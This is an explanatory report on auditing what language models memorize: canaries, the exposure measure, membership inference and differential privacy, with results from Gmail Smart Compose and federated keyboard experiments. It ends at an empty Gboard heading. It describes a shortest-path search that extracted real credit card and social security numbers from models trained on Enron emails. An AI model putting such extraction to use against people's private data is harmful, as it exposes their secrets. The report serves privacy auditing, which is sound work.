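# Canaries, exposure and membership inference as audits of what a model has memorized

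## What canaries and membership tests are for

Canary tests and membership inference are two methods for finding out what a model has retained from particular items in its training data. Privacy researchers developed them for models that companies train on other people's text, such as emails and phone messages. Such a model might complete one user's sentence with another user's account number. The methods also apply, though imperfectly, to a model that a company trains on its own papers.

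Suppose an AI developer has trained a model on several years of internal documents so that it can help staff with research. One of the documents is a memo describing a learning-rate schedule. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights in many small steps. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the schedule sets how that rate rises and falls over the run. A better schedule saves computing time, and the developer would prefer that competitors not have this one. In this report, the model is an example of a research model, which does or assists research and may have learned from its developer's internal documents. The schedule is an example of a sensitive technique, a method that the developer wants kept secret and that people can state in many wordings and use without quoting anything.

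After training, the developer wants to know whether the model retained the memo's exact sentences, a few of its numbers, its method but not its wording, or nothing. The weights are a very long list of numbers, and nobody can look up a memo in them. An auditor therefore has to work from the model's behavior, chiefly the probabilities it assigns to text.

### How a model assigns probability to a string

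A language model processes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) at a time. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced canaries for language models, uses a nursery rhyme as an example. After "Mary had a little", a model gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, even though "the" is a much more common word, because the sentence needs a noun there.

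The probability of a whole string is the product of these separate probabilities, each one taken given the tokens before it:

Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

For any string of reasonable length this product is minute, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood. Log-perplexity, as Carlini and colleagues define it, is the same quantity in base 2 with the sign reversed:

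log-perplexity = −log₂ Pr(x₁ … xₙ)

The unit is the bit. If a model gives the three tokens of a string the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the string has probability 1/64 and a log-perplexity of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Each further bit halves the probability, so a low figure marks text that the model treats as likely. (Many other papers use "perplexity" for an average per token. The figure here is a total, and it grows with the length of the string.)

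A low log-perplexity on the memo doesn't show that the model memorized it, because predictable text scores low anyway. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with "Mary had a little lamb" and "correct horse battery staple". Any decent model of English will assign the nursery rhyme a lower log-perplexity than the four unrelated words, even if the rhyme never appeared in its training data and the four words did. Similarly, a sentence in the memo about a learning rate that rises linearly and then falls along a cosine curve would score low on any model trained on published machine-learning papers, since many of them describe that schedule. A sentence giving an odd step count at which the rate suddenly drops might score high even if training on the memo had made that sentence much more likely. To separate memorization from predictability, the auditor needs other strings that were just as plausible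 in advance and that the model never saw.

### Unintended memorization, canaries and extraction

Real documents seldom come with a set of comparable alternatives, so Carlini and colleagues create one. A canary is a synthetic training record containing a randomly chosen secret, planted so that an auditor can measure how much the model memorizes it. Their standard example is "The random number is 281265017". Because the auditor drew the nine digits at random, every other nine-digit number is a fair comparison. If the model assigns the planted number a much higher probability than the others, the cause is almost certainly training on it.

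They added this sentence to the Penn Treebank, a 5-megabyte collection of financial news, and trained a small model that predicts one character at a time. The planted sentence scored 14.63 bits, the lowest score for any nine-digit number. The next lowest, which differs in a single digit, scored 18.56 bits, so the model assigned the planted number about fifteen times the probability. Exposure, the measure Carlini and colleagues built on this comparison, converts the planted secret's rank among all possible secrets into bits.

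Canaries and membership tests detect unintended memorization, which is the retention of training content that does not help with the task the model is trained for. Carlini (2019), in *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data. Unlike overfitting, which is a property of the whole dataset, memorization concerns one item in it, so a developer who watches only the usual training curves will miss it. In one of Carlini's experiments, exposure had already peaked by the time the model's error on unseen text began to rise.

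The definition fits a customer's Social Security number, which doesn't help the model predict anyone else's sentences. It fits the memo less well. If the model retains the memo's reference number or its author's telephone extension, that is plainly unintended. But the schedule is useful for the work the developer trained the model to do, so a research model that absorbed it would be working as designed. Carlini and colleagues did have trade secrets in mind, and they warn that a model trained on corporate data could complete an obscure engineering phrase with the rest of a proprietary design. Their canaries, however, measure the retention of content that is useless by construction, and can't by themselves show whether the result carries over to useful content.

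Extraction means getting a model to output training content that the prompt does not supply. In another experiment on the same news text, Carlini and colleagues planted the single sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120". The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole collection, and they stopped training before it began to overfit. When given the opening words and the first two to four digits, the model still completed the number.

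A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has not memorized something. For the random-number canary, Carlini reports that the prompt "the random number is" did not make the model produce the planted number, but adding the number's first four digits did. The planted number had ranked first among all nine-digit possibilities throughout. An auditor who tried only the first prompt would have wrongly concluded that the model had not memorized the number.

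"Canary" can also mean a marker string, a fixed, known identifier that publishers put in documents so that developers can filter those documents out of training data or recognize them later. The same marker string may label thousands of files, whereas an auditor draws a canary's secret at random for one test, which makes it possible to measure memorization.

### Members, non-members and differential privacy

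The memo's contents, unlike a canary's, are not random, so an auditor who wants to test the memo itself uses membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given record was in the training data. Records that were in the data are called members, and comparable records that were not are called non-members. The auditor usually computes a score for each record and flags those that pass some threshold as members.

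Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, work at Google Research with models that have gone through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on top of a general pretrained model. Their score for a record c is the log-likelihood that it gained in that round:

s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | pretrained model)

The subtraction deals with the nursery-rhyme problem because a sentence's likelihood before fine-tuning no longer raises its score. Mitchell and colleagues test how well the score separates members from non-members by inserting 3,000 canaries into the training data and holding out another 3,000 from the same source as a control.

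A membership test's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a test that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100 percent. Suppose the developer's archive holds 100 memos that went into training and 10,000 similar ones that did not, and a test flags half the members with a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 50 members and 100 non-members, so two flags in three are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues therefore report the true positive rate at fixed false positive rates of 1 and 10 percent.

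Attacks like these can reveal leakage but cannot prove its absence. Differential privacy instead sets a proven limit on how much one record, or one user's records, can change the distribution of trained models. The training procedure includes deliberate random noise, so the same data could produce many different models. If the developer ran the training twice, once with the memo and once without it, the two distributions of possible models would be so similar that an observer holding one model could do little better than guess which run produced it. Two numbers, ε and δ, set how much better, and smaller values mean a stricter limit. The limit applies to one record at a time, so if forty memos describe the same schedule, together they may leave a much larger trace than the guarantee allows for any one of them.

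Carlini describes a differential privacy proof as an upper bound on leakage and the exposure test as a lower bound, with the true amount probably somewhere between. A privacy audit uses an attack's success rate to calculate a statistical lower bound on ε, the privacy parameter for which the proof gives an upper bound.

### Three questions about one memo

A developer who asks for a "memorization audit" may have any of three questions in mind, and can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

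Canaries test whether a training process memorizes rare strings. The developer plants random records among the memos, trains the model and measures how strongly it favors those records. The result applies to that training process, with its particular model size, data mixture and number of repetitions. It applies to the memo only by analogy, because the memo is not random and may exist in several drafts.

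Membership inference tests whether a particular document, such as a memo, was in the training data. A developer with good records can often check the file list, so the test is more useful to outsiders, or when copies of the memo have spread through chat threads and meeting notes. A correct answer reveals fairly little. Mitchell and colleagues call membership inference the easier task for an attacker, who is assumed to have the full text already and learns only that it was used. In their harder test, reconstruction, they give the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and check whether it produces the next 10. They then subtract the successes on canaries the model never saw, since ordinary regularities of language make some endings guessable.

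To find out whether the model can state or use the memo's schedule, the auditor would have to test that capability, for example by asking the model to plan a new training run and checking whether it recommends the schedule, in whatever words or code. Neither log-perplexity nor a membership score measures this.

The answers can differ for the same model. It may recommend the schedule because it learned the method from a configuration file, even though the memo was never in its training data. It may have trained on the memo, and a membership test may flag the memo with confidence, but the model may still be unable to apply the method because it retained only a slight preference for the memo's phrasing. It may also arrive at the schedule from published papers, in which case it has the capability but the memo leaked nothing. A model that shows no trace of any canary may still have learned the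 schedule, since a method that recurs across documents and helps with the task is far easier to learn than nine random digits seen once.

### Why research models raise the question now

AI developers have begun to give their models a good part of their own research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic said on September 17, 2026, that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic added that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it had measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic derived the figure itself from internal work records, including Slack messages.

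Developers guard the methods involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the pace of Anthropic's development between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, saying it could help other developers.

A model can use secret methods without having trained on them. If a researcher pastes the memo into a prompt, the model can use the schedule for that session without any change to its weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a system of this sort, which has access to internal documents, Slack and email and helps security staff trace leaks. Because access alone leaves nothing in the weights, a memorization audit becomes relevant only once the memo, or a transcript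 of work that drew on it, enters a training set.

There is little public evidence on whether developers train models on their own research documents, and most of it concerns code. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* states that the company trains models on logs of its internal engineering work, including code edits, build results and code reviews. Google is also relying more on models trained on its internal code and cannot release them publicly, according to anonymous sources in The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* attributes this restriction to the trade secrets the models contain. SpaceX, the company behind the Grok models, told employees in August 2026 that it would train Grok on their data, according to *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, a newsletter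 article relaying a Business Insider report. None of these accounts mentions research memos, and no developer appears to have said publicly that it trains a research model on its own research documents. The lack of such statements is weak evidence either way, because developers generally disclose little about their training data.

Keeping such a model in-house may not stop what it learned from spreading. According to heise, Google's internal models can serve as a step toward better public ones. If that step involves training the public model on text the internal one generates, the text can carry traces of the original documents. Mitchell and colleagues could still identify many of their canaries from a fine-tuned model's synthetic output alone.

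## How exposure is defined and computed

Carlini and colleagues first posted their paper on the exposure test in 2018 and presented the test at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2019. To run the test, an auditor must be able to add text to the training data and read the trained model's output probabilities.

### From a format to a rank

The auditor first writes a format, which is a sentence with blanks in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blanks that can each hold any digit. The candidate set, written R, contains everything that could fill the blanks, in this case all one billion strings from 000000000 to 999999999. Carlini and colleagues report that the exact format matters little in practice, but the choice of candidate set matters a lot. Candidates unlike anything else in the training data approximate the worst case for memorization, while candidates that resemble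 ordinary text give a result closer to the average. However, the format did matter in a test in their appendix, where plain digits reached an average exposure of about 6 bits after ten passes through the data and digits separated by dashes reached about 11.

The auditor then draws one candidate uniformly at random and writes it into the blanks. The completed sentence is the canary. An auditor usually makes several canaries, each with its own secret, and plants some once and others tens, hundreds or thousands of times.

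Training should match the developer's real run in every setting, because settings that seem unrelated to privacy can change exposure. In one set of small models, Carlini and colleagues raised the batch size, the number of examples used in each weight update, from 16 to 128. Average exposure rose from 9.0 to 32.5 bits, although test loss (error on unseen text) stayed about the same.

After training, the auditor computes the log-perplexity of the sentence once for every candidate. The rank of the secret is the number of candidates, including the secret itself, that the model finds at least as likely as the secret:

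rank(secret) = number of candidates t in R with log-perplexity(t) ≤ log-perplexity(secret)

A secret with rank 1 is more likely than every alternative. Ties count against memorization, so if a model gave every candidate the same probability, the secret would rank last. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on how language models memorize private data, follows the same convention and defines the rank as one plus the number of decoys that score at least as high. With |R| standing for the number of candidates, the formula for exposure is:

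exposure(secret) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(secret)

The auditor does this for each canary and plots exposure against dose.

### Why the formula takes this form

Carlini and colleagues derive exposure from guessing entropy, the average number of guesses that someone needs to find an unknown value with the best available strategy. Suppose an attacker knows the format and wants the nine digits. Without the model, the attacker can only try candidates in an arbitrary order, and will need about |R|/2 guesses on average, or 500 million. With the model, the attacker can sort the candidates by log-perplexity and start from the most likely. The number of guesses is then exactly the secret's rank. The logarithm of the saving is

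log₂ [ (|R|/2) / rank ] = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank − 1

Carlini and colleagues drop the constant 1 to simplify later formulas and call the result exposure. Because of the dropped 1, an exposure of 8 bits means that access to the model cuts the expected number of guesses by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. They point out that guessing in order of likelihood may not be the best strategy, so a better one might need even fewer guesses.

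For a nine-digit secret the highest possible exposure is log₂(10⁹), about 29.9 bits. The table gives some other values.

| Rank of the planted number | Share of candidates at least as likely | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a billion | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | one in a million | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a thousand | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | half | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | all | 0 |

Halving a secret's rank always adds one bit of exposure, so moving from second place to first raises exposure as much as moving from 500 millionth to 250 millionth.

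### Exposure as a p-value

The two logarithms combine into one:

exposure = −log₂ ( rank / |R| )

The fraction in brackets is the probability that a fresh random candidate would be at least as likely as the planted secret. It is also a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had retained nothing of the canary. In that case the model's ranking of the candidates would be independent of the auditor's draw, so the secret would be equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The secret would land in the top half with probability 1/2, in the top quarter with probability 1/4, and in general would have an exposure of at least k bits with probability about 2⁻ᵏ.

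This argument doesn't require the model to treat all digits alike. A model trained on financial news may well give round numbers a higher probability than others, but that doesn't make a random draw more likely to pick one. The argument fails if the auditor chooses the secret by hand. Someone who plants 100000000 because it is easy to spot in the output may find that it ranks high even in a model never trained on it.

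*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) calculates the exposure to expect from chance alone. Half of all unmemorized canaries have an exposure of 1 or more, and a quarter have 2 or more. The mean is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, which is higher than the median because a few canaries score far above the rest by chance. Jagielski therefore prefers the median. He also relates exposure to membership inference. If an auditor flagged every string with at least as high a likelihood under the model as a given canary, the false positive rate would be about 2^(−e), where e is the canary's exposure. For a canary with an exposure of 10 bits, the test would wrongly flag about one non-member in a thousand.

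An auditor who plants many canaries and looks at the highest score needs a stricter threshold. A single unmemorized canary reaches 6 bits with probability 1/64. Among 64 independent unmemorized canaries, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (63/64)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.635

or about 63 percent, so a top score of 6 bits is what an auditor should expect from a model that memorized nothing. To keep the risk of any false alarm among the 64 below 1 percent, the auditor can require a p-value of 0.01/64 from each, which is about 12.6 bits. If the secrets are four-digit codes, with a ceiling of 13.3 bits, only a canary that ranks first among all 10,000 codes passes.

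The auditor has to draw a new secret for each training run to make the tests independent. If a reused secret is a number to which such models assign high probability even without training on it, it will rank high in every run.

A low exposure is also weak evidence that a canary had no effect. A canary with an exposure of 2 bits might have ranked in the top quarter by luck, or training might have moved it there from the middle of the ordering. Telling these cases apart takes many canaries. If 65 out of 100 score above 1 bit, luck is a poor explanation, because chance predicts 50 and would produce 65 or more only about 0.2 percent of the time.

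### Estimating exposure without scoring every candidate

Computing exposure exactly requires scoring every candidate, which is easy when the set is small. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of canaries in fine-tuning, uses four-digit codes and scores all 10,000. Carlini estimated in 2019 that scoring every nine-digit number took a few hours on a graphics processor, but that scoring every sixteen-digit card number would take thousands of years of processor time. For large sets, Carlini and colleagues offer two approximations, which *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) still recommends.

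One way to approximate exposure is to score a random sample of candidates and count how many are at least as likely as the secret. If 250 of 1,000 sampled numbers are, the estimated exposure is −log₂(0.25), or 2 bits. This method assumes only that the auditor draws the sample in the same way as the secret. However, a sample of n candidates can't resolve exposures above log₂ n, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates and 20 bits for a million. If the secret is more likely than all 1,000 sampled numbers, the auditor learns that its exposure is probably around 10 bits or more, but can't tell 12 bits from 29. Estimates become rough even below the limit. If a secret's true exposure is 16 bits, only about 15 candidates in a sample of a million would be at least as likely, and chance variation in that count makes the estimate uncertain by roughly a third of a bit in either direction.

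The other approximation fits a curve. The auditor scores a sample of candidates, plots a histogram of their log-perplexities and fits a skew-normal distribution to it, which is a bell curve with an extra parameter that lets it lean to one side. The estimate uses the area under the fitted curve to the left of the secret's log-perplexity:

exposure ≈ −log₂ ( area under the curve from 0 to the secret's log-perplexity )

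Because the curve extends below the lowest sampled value, it gives an exposure estimate even when the secret scores lower than every candidate in the sample. The estimate has no upper limit, so a nine-digit canary can have an estimated exposure of 31 or 38 bits, although its true exposure can't exceed 29.9. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful because the estimate shows whether a secret ranks first narrowly or by a wide margin.

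The method assumes that the curve has the right shape in the region where the auditor has no samples. Carlini and colleagues checked the fit on a million scored candidates with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and found no significant mismatch (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that the curve fits the bulk of the distribution, but weaker evidence that it fits the far edge, where a highly exposed secret lies and the test is least sensitive. The random-number experiment gives another reason to expect a poor fit there. The candidates ranked just behind the planted number were all close variants of it, such as the same number with one digit changed. Training on the planted number had made these variants more likely too, and a smooth curve fitted to the other candidates does not account for them.

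Exposure estimates above the ceiling can't be read as p-values. With a billion candidates, an unmemorized secret still ranks first once in a billion draws, so no result can have a p-value below 10⁻⁹. An estimate of 38 bits indicates that the secret scored far better than the other candidates, but it is no stronger evidence against chance than the secret's first-place rank.

### What the first experiments found

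Carlini and colleagues worked mostly with recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. This design was common in language models at the time, but today's large models use a different one. The results are therefore mainly of historical interest, and the figures don't transfer to current systems.

Before defining exposure, the researchers planted a social security number in the Penn Treebank news text and trained a model on it. The model could complete the number from its first few digits, whether they took the most likely character at each step or searched more broadly. But this kind of experiment gives only a yes or no for each prompt. They defined exposure so that they could measure partial memorization and compare training methods.

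They then tracked exposure during training on a tenth of the news text. They put a random-number canary near the beginning and turned off shuffling, so that the canary appeared at the same point in each epoch, or pass through the data. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary, then drifted and sometimes fell until the next epoch. It was about 3 bits after the first epoch and 8 after the third. An unmemorized canary reaches 3 bits one time in eight, so the first figure alone would be weak evidence of memorization, but the jumps at each repetition make it clear that training on the canary raised its exposure.

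The experiment that separated memorization from overfitting used 5% of the text. Its estimated exposure peaked at epoch 10 and was lower at epoch 40, even though the secret ranked first throughout that period. Exact exposure stayed at its maximum, so only the fitted curve could show the decline.

The translation experiment added a sentence containing a social security number, with its Vietnamese equivalent, to 100,000 English–Vietnamese sentence pairs. It measured the probability the model gave the Vietnamese sentence, given the English one. The model received the correct preceding words at each position, so that one wrong word would not spoil the score for the rest. After one insertion, the canary had an exposure of about 10 bits, which the paper describes as "1,000 times more likely" than chance. This means that only about one candidate in a thousand ranked as high as the planted number.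 The number's actual probability might have been much more or much less than 1,000 times the average. After four insertions, the model had memorized the canary completely.

The largest of these laboratory experiments used WikiText-103, a 500-megabyte collection of Wikipedia articles, and a language model that was among the best of its time. Each canary consisted of eight words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 267,735, so its maximum exposure was about 144 bits. Carlini and colleagues planted the canary five times and trained many versions of the model with different settings. They could extract the canary from the version with the lowest test loss, but other versions performed nearly as well with much lower exposure. A developer could therefore choose a version that memorized much less and was only slightly less accurate. In the same paper, they applied the test to Smart Compose, Gmail's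 sentence-completion feature.

In a comparison of network designs of about the same size, recurrent networks reached exposures of 35 to 38 bits, while convolutional networks, which process a fixed window of text, reached 18 to 24. The convolutional networks were also less accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

### Extracting a secret from the model

High exposure matters little unless someone can use it to recover the secret. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote an extraction algorithm that finds the most likely candidate without scoring all of them.

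The algorithm searches a tree of partial strings. The root is the empty string, and each branch adds one token. A branch's length is the number of bits the new token adds to the log-perplexity, so the distance from the root to a complete string is that string's log-perplexity. Finding the most likely secret therefore means finding the shortest route to a complete string, and the researchers adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-route method, to do this. The adapted algorithm keeps a list of strings, repeatedly takes the one closest to the root, and replaces it with all its one-token extensions. Adding a token never shortens the distance, so the first complete string taken from the list must be the most likely.

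A two-digit example shows why the shortest-path search can succeed where ordinary text generation fails. Suppose a model gives "0" a probability of 1/2 as the first digit and "2" a probability of 1/4. After "0" it gives every digit a probability of 1/10, but after "2" it gives "8" a probability of 7/8. A program that always takes the most likely next digit starts with "0" and ends with a string of probability 1/20. The shortest-path search also extends "0" first, at a distance of 1 bit, but all the extensions lie 4.3 bits from the root. It then extends "2", at 2 bits, and finds "28" at 2.2 bits. This string has a probability of 7/32, more than four times as high. Similarly, the most likely first digit for the random-number canary was 0, but the planted number began with 2.

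Carlini and colleagues made the search 50 to 500 times faster by extending many partial strings at once. The first complete string found this way is no longer certain to be the most likely one, so they continued the search for as many steps as it had already taken and kept the most likely string it found. For a fully memorized nine-digit canary, the search needed about 100,000 queries, compared with a billion for an exhaustive search.

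They then trained a series of models with different exposures and tried to extract the canary from each. Extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. Exposure computed from the exact rank could be at most about 30 bits for this candidate set, so extraction started to work at about the point where the fitted curve clearly ranked the canary first.

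Canaries are artificial, so the researchers repeated the exercise on secrets that people had written in real emails. They used the Enron dataset, several hundred thousand employee emails that a US regulator released while investigating the company. They removed attachments, quoted replies and mass mailings, then trained a separate model on the emails of each employee who had sent at least one social security or credit card number. They report on ten such numbers from six people. The search recovered two credit card numbers, with estimated exposures of 48 and 52 bits, and one social security number, with 32 bits. The other seven numbers had exposures between 10 and 36 bits. The search took a few hours, but it ran on a local copy of the model, could score thousands of strings at once, and started from the right format and surrounding text. The task would be much harder for an outsider querying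 a commercial service, which may return only the generated text.

### Regularization and differential privacy

Carlini and colleagues tested whether three regularization techniques, which developers use to reduce overfitting, also prevent memorization. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced overfitting on a small sample of the news text but had no effect on exposure. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network at each training step, made no statistically significant difference at rates that left accuracy intact. Quantization stores each weight with less precision. Cutting each weight from 32 bits to 8 left the model far too small to hold a copy of the text, but the canary still ranked first and remained extractable.

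Differentially private training limits how far any one example can move the weights at each step and then adds random noise. The researchers trained seven models this way on the news text with one canary, and compared them with two trained normally. They used two rules for updating the weights, RMSProp and SGD, and RMSProp gave much better models.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure in bits |
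|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp, no privacy | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| SGD, no privacy | none | 1.86 | 9.5 |
| SGD, private | no finite bound | 2.11 | 3.6 |
| RMSProp, private | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| RMSProp, private | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| RMSProp, private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| RMSProp, private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| RMSProp, private | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| RMSProp, private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Only the RMSProp model trained without differential privacy allowed extraction. Even at ε = 10⁹, where the mathematical guarantee is worthless, exposure fell from 31.0 to 2.8 bits with a modest loss of accuracy. Limiting each example's influence and adding a little noise evidently reduces memorization a lot, even where nobody can prove that it does. Private training ran 10 to 100 times slower.

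The table in Carlini and colleagues' paper supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that differential privacy removes the memorization entirely. One canary per model can't distinguish no memorization from a little, and an unmemorized canary reaches 3.6 bits about one time in twelve. All seven private models had exposures above 1 bit, the median for chance, which would happen only once in 128 trials with seven independent canaries. But the researchers appear to have planted the same canary in every model, so the pattern could come from slight memorization or from a number to which these models assign a slightly higher probability than most. Testing several canaries with fresh secrets in each model could have distinguished these explanations.

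### What exposure does not measure

Exposure measures how a secret ranks against its alternatives, so a secret can have high exposure even when the model is unlikely to output it. The random-number canary ranked first, with the highest exposure possible, but its log-perplexity of 14.63 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 25,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore report both the exposure of each canary and whether the model produces the code when it takes the most likely token at each step. They also find that dose, timing and the surrounding text can each change the outcome considerably.

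Exposures are not directly comparable across candidate sets of different sizes. *TRAP* ranks each real personal detail against at most 63 others of the same type, so its exposures have a ceiling of 6 bits. A secret with 6 bits of exposure ranks first among 64 candidates, but only about 156th among 10,000 four-digit codes. The probability of ranking that high by chance is about 1 in 64 in both cases, but an attacker guessing in rank order would find the first secret in one guess and the second in about 156. Similarly, in the Enron results, the search extracted a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits but failed on a card number with 36. For nine digits, 32 bits is above the ceiling, while for sixteen digits the ceiling is about 53 bits, so about 150,000 candidates would rank as high as the card number. Carlini and colleagues chose not to rescale the measure, because revealing one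 secret out of a vast number of possibilities does more harm than revealing one out of a few dozen.

Exposure depends on the kind of candidates as well as their number, and choosing suitable ones is especially difficult when the secrets are real data. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) apply exposure to models that predict where a person will go next from their past locations. If they ranked a real person's three-day route against random sequences of places, the real route would easily rank first, because random sequences make no sense as journeys. They instead compare each route with held-out routes of people who move in similar ways. The p-value reading then holds only approximately, because the real route is not a random draw from the comparison set.

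These comparison sets range from 100 to 144,891 routes, so the maximum exposure ranges from 6.6 to 17.1 bits. To compare people, Kouam and colleagues divide each rank by the size of its set. The result equals 2 to the power of minus the exposure, so it carries the same information on a different scale, and a small set still limits how low it can go. A simple recurrent model trained on mobile phone records from Shenzhen ranked two-thirds of its training routes in the top tenth of their comparison sets.

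They also ran the original test on the same models, planting one artificial route in the training data and comparing it with 10,000 random routes. In some models the artificial route scored far above most of the real ones, and in another it scored near the bottom of their range. Luck could explain part of the mismatch, since each model had only one canary. But these models are trained to learn the regular patterns in real routes, and a random route is an oddity, so there is little reason to expect a model to retain the two equally well.

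## Canary tests of Gmail and keyboard models

Google has run canary tests on the models behind Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish a sentence in Gmail, and Gboard, its phone keyboard. Both models learn from people's private writing. They should learn phrases that many people use but nothing that only one person wrote, so a random phrase planted in the training data is a reasonable stand-in for text they should not retain.

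### Smart Compose

Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, a recurrent network with millions of parameters that Google trained on the emails of millions of users. Each canary was seven or five random words. The first two and last two were context that an attacker was assumed to know, and the middle three words (or one, in the five-word canaries) were the secret. The researchers inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion word sequences. The canaries did not affect its accuracy.

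A canary that occurred once in the billion sequences had negligible exposure. Exposure rose with the number of insertions but reached only about 10 bits at 10,000, meaning that about one random alternative in a thousand was at least as likely as the planted words. The risk of disclosure at this exposure depends on the length of the secret. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, about 20 single words would be at least as likely as a one-word secret, which leaves an attacker with a short list. For a three-word secret, there would be about 8 billion such alternatives. Carlini and colleagues report that even their highest exposure was far too low for their search algorithm to find a canary. This is easy to accept for the three-word secrets, but less so for the one-word secrets if they reached the same exposure.

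They concluded that Google could "empirically ensure" that the model never exposes a private word sequence from one user's emails, provided it interpreted the test properly and limited how much the model drew from any small group of users. "Never" is too strong for a test that used one kind of string and one way of looking for it. They list possible safeguards, including limits on how often a unique sequence occurs or enters training, a cap on the influence of individual examples, and added noise. In their account of the test, they do not identify any that Google adopted.

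The test also counted copies of a canary without regard to who had written them. A sentence-completion model ought to learn a phrase that 10,000 people each write once, but not necessarily one that a single person writes 10,000 times, which may be an account number in an email signature. Google's next tests, on keyboard models, varied the number of people and the number of copies separately.

### Canaries in federated learning

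Google trained its keyboard models with federated learning, which leaves the training text on users' phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to a sample of phones. Each phone trains its copy on the text stored there and returns only the change in the weights. The server averages these changes, updates the shared model and starts another round with a new sample. In ordinary central training, the developer holds all the text in one place, shuffles it and updates the model after every small batch.

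The shared model can still memorize text that stays on the phones. Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (2020) by adapting the canary test to data that belongs to separate users. For each canary, they set the probability that a given user would have it, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000, and the share of the text it would replace for each user who had it, which was 1, 10 or 100 percent.

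The test was a simulation on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, divided among about 392,000 simulated users with some 2,000 words each. The model had 1.3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each canary was five random words, such as "qualifier winded alike configs txt". There were 90 canaries, ten for each of nine combinations of settings. Each reached between 4 and 103 users, and the number of copies ranged from 13 to about 24,500.

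Thakkar and colleagues used two tests of memorization. In the ranking test, they compared the likelihood of the canary's last four words with that of 2 million random four-word phrases, all conditioned on the canary's first word. They counted the canary as memorized if it ranked first. In the other test, they gave the model the first word and ran a beam search, which builds a continuation word by word and keeps only the five most likely partial phrases at each step. They counted the canary as memorized if the search returned its last four words as the most likely continuation.

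The ranking test is much easier to pass than the beam search test. Four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10¹⁶ phrases, so even if a canary ranks above 2 million of them, the model could still score billions of others as more likely. The ranking test requires the full canary in advance, while beam search needs only the first word.

| Arrangement of the text | Training method | Memorized by ranking test, of 90 | Memorized by beam search, of 90 |
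|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Ordinary central | 52–54 | 42–45 |
| Shuffled | Federated averaging | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Grouped by user | Ordinary central | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Grouped by user | Federated averaging | 19–26 | 0–2 |

The ranges cover several batch sizes, and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point across all the models. Models trained with standard federated learning (last row) memorized far fewer canaries than models trained with ordinary central training (first row). This reduction depended on keeping each user's text together, because averaging increased memorization when the text was shuffled.

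A likely reason is that grouping also keeps the copies of a canary together. If a canary fills all the text of about 80 users and each round samples 500 users, only about one round in ten will include any of them. If the developer shuffles the same text among all 392,000 users, about 5 percent of them will hold a copy, so each round will include about 25 users whose updates push the model slightly toward the canary.

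Thakkar and colleagues then added the two components of differentially private training: clipping, which caps each user's update, and random noise, which is added to the average of the updates. With 5,000 users a round and text grouped by user, clipping alone cut the number of memorized canaries from 26 to 11 by the ranking test and from 2 to none by beam search. With both clipping and noise, the counts were 12 and none. On shuffled text, clipping cut the ranking count from 65 to 58, and adding noise reduced it to 48.

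Training made 100 passes over the data. When the researchers stopped after 10 passes, neither test found a canary in the models trained on grouped text, with or without noise, but accuracy fell from about 24 to 21 percent. They conclude that the models with a formal privacy guarantee memorized least. For grouped text, however, clipping and shorter training account for nearly all of the reduction in memorization. The noise made the guarantee possible (ε was 18.8 after 100 passes and 5.6 after 10) but had no measurable effect on the number of canaries found.

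### The Gboard production test

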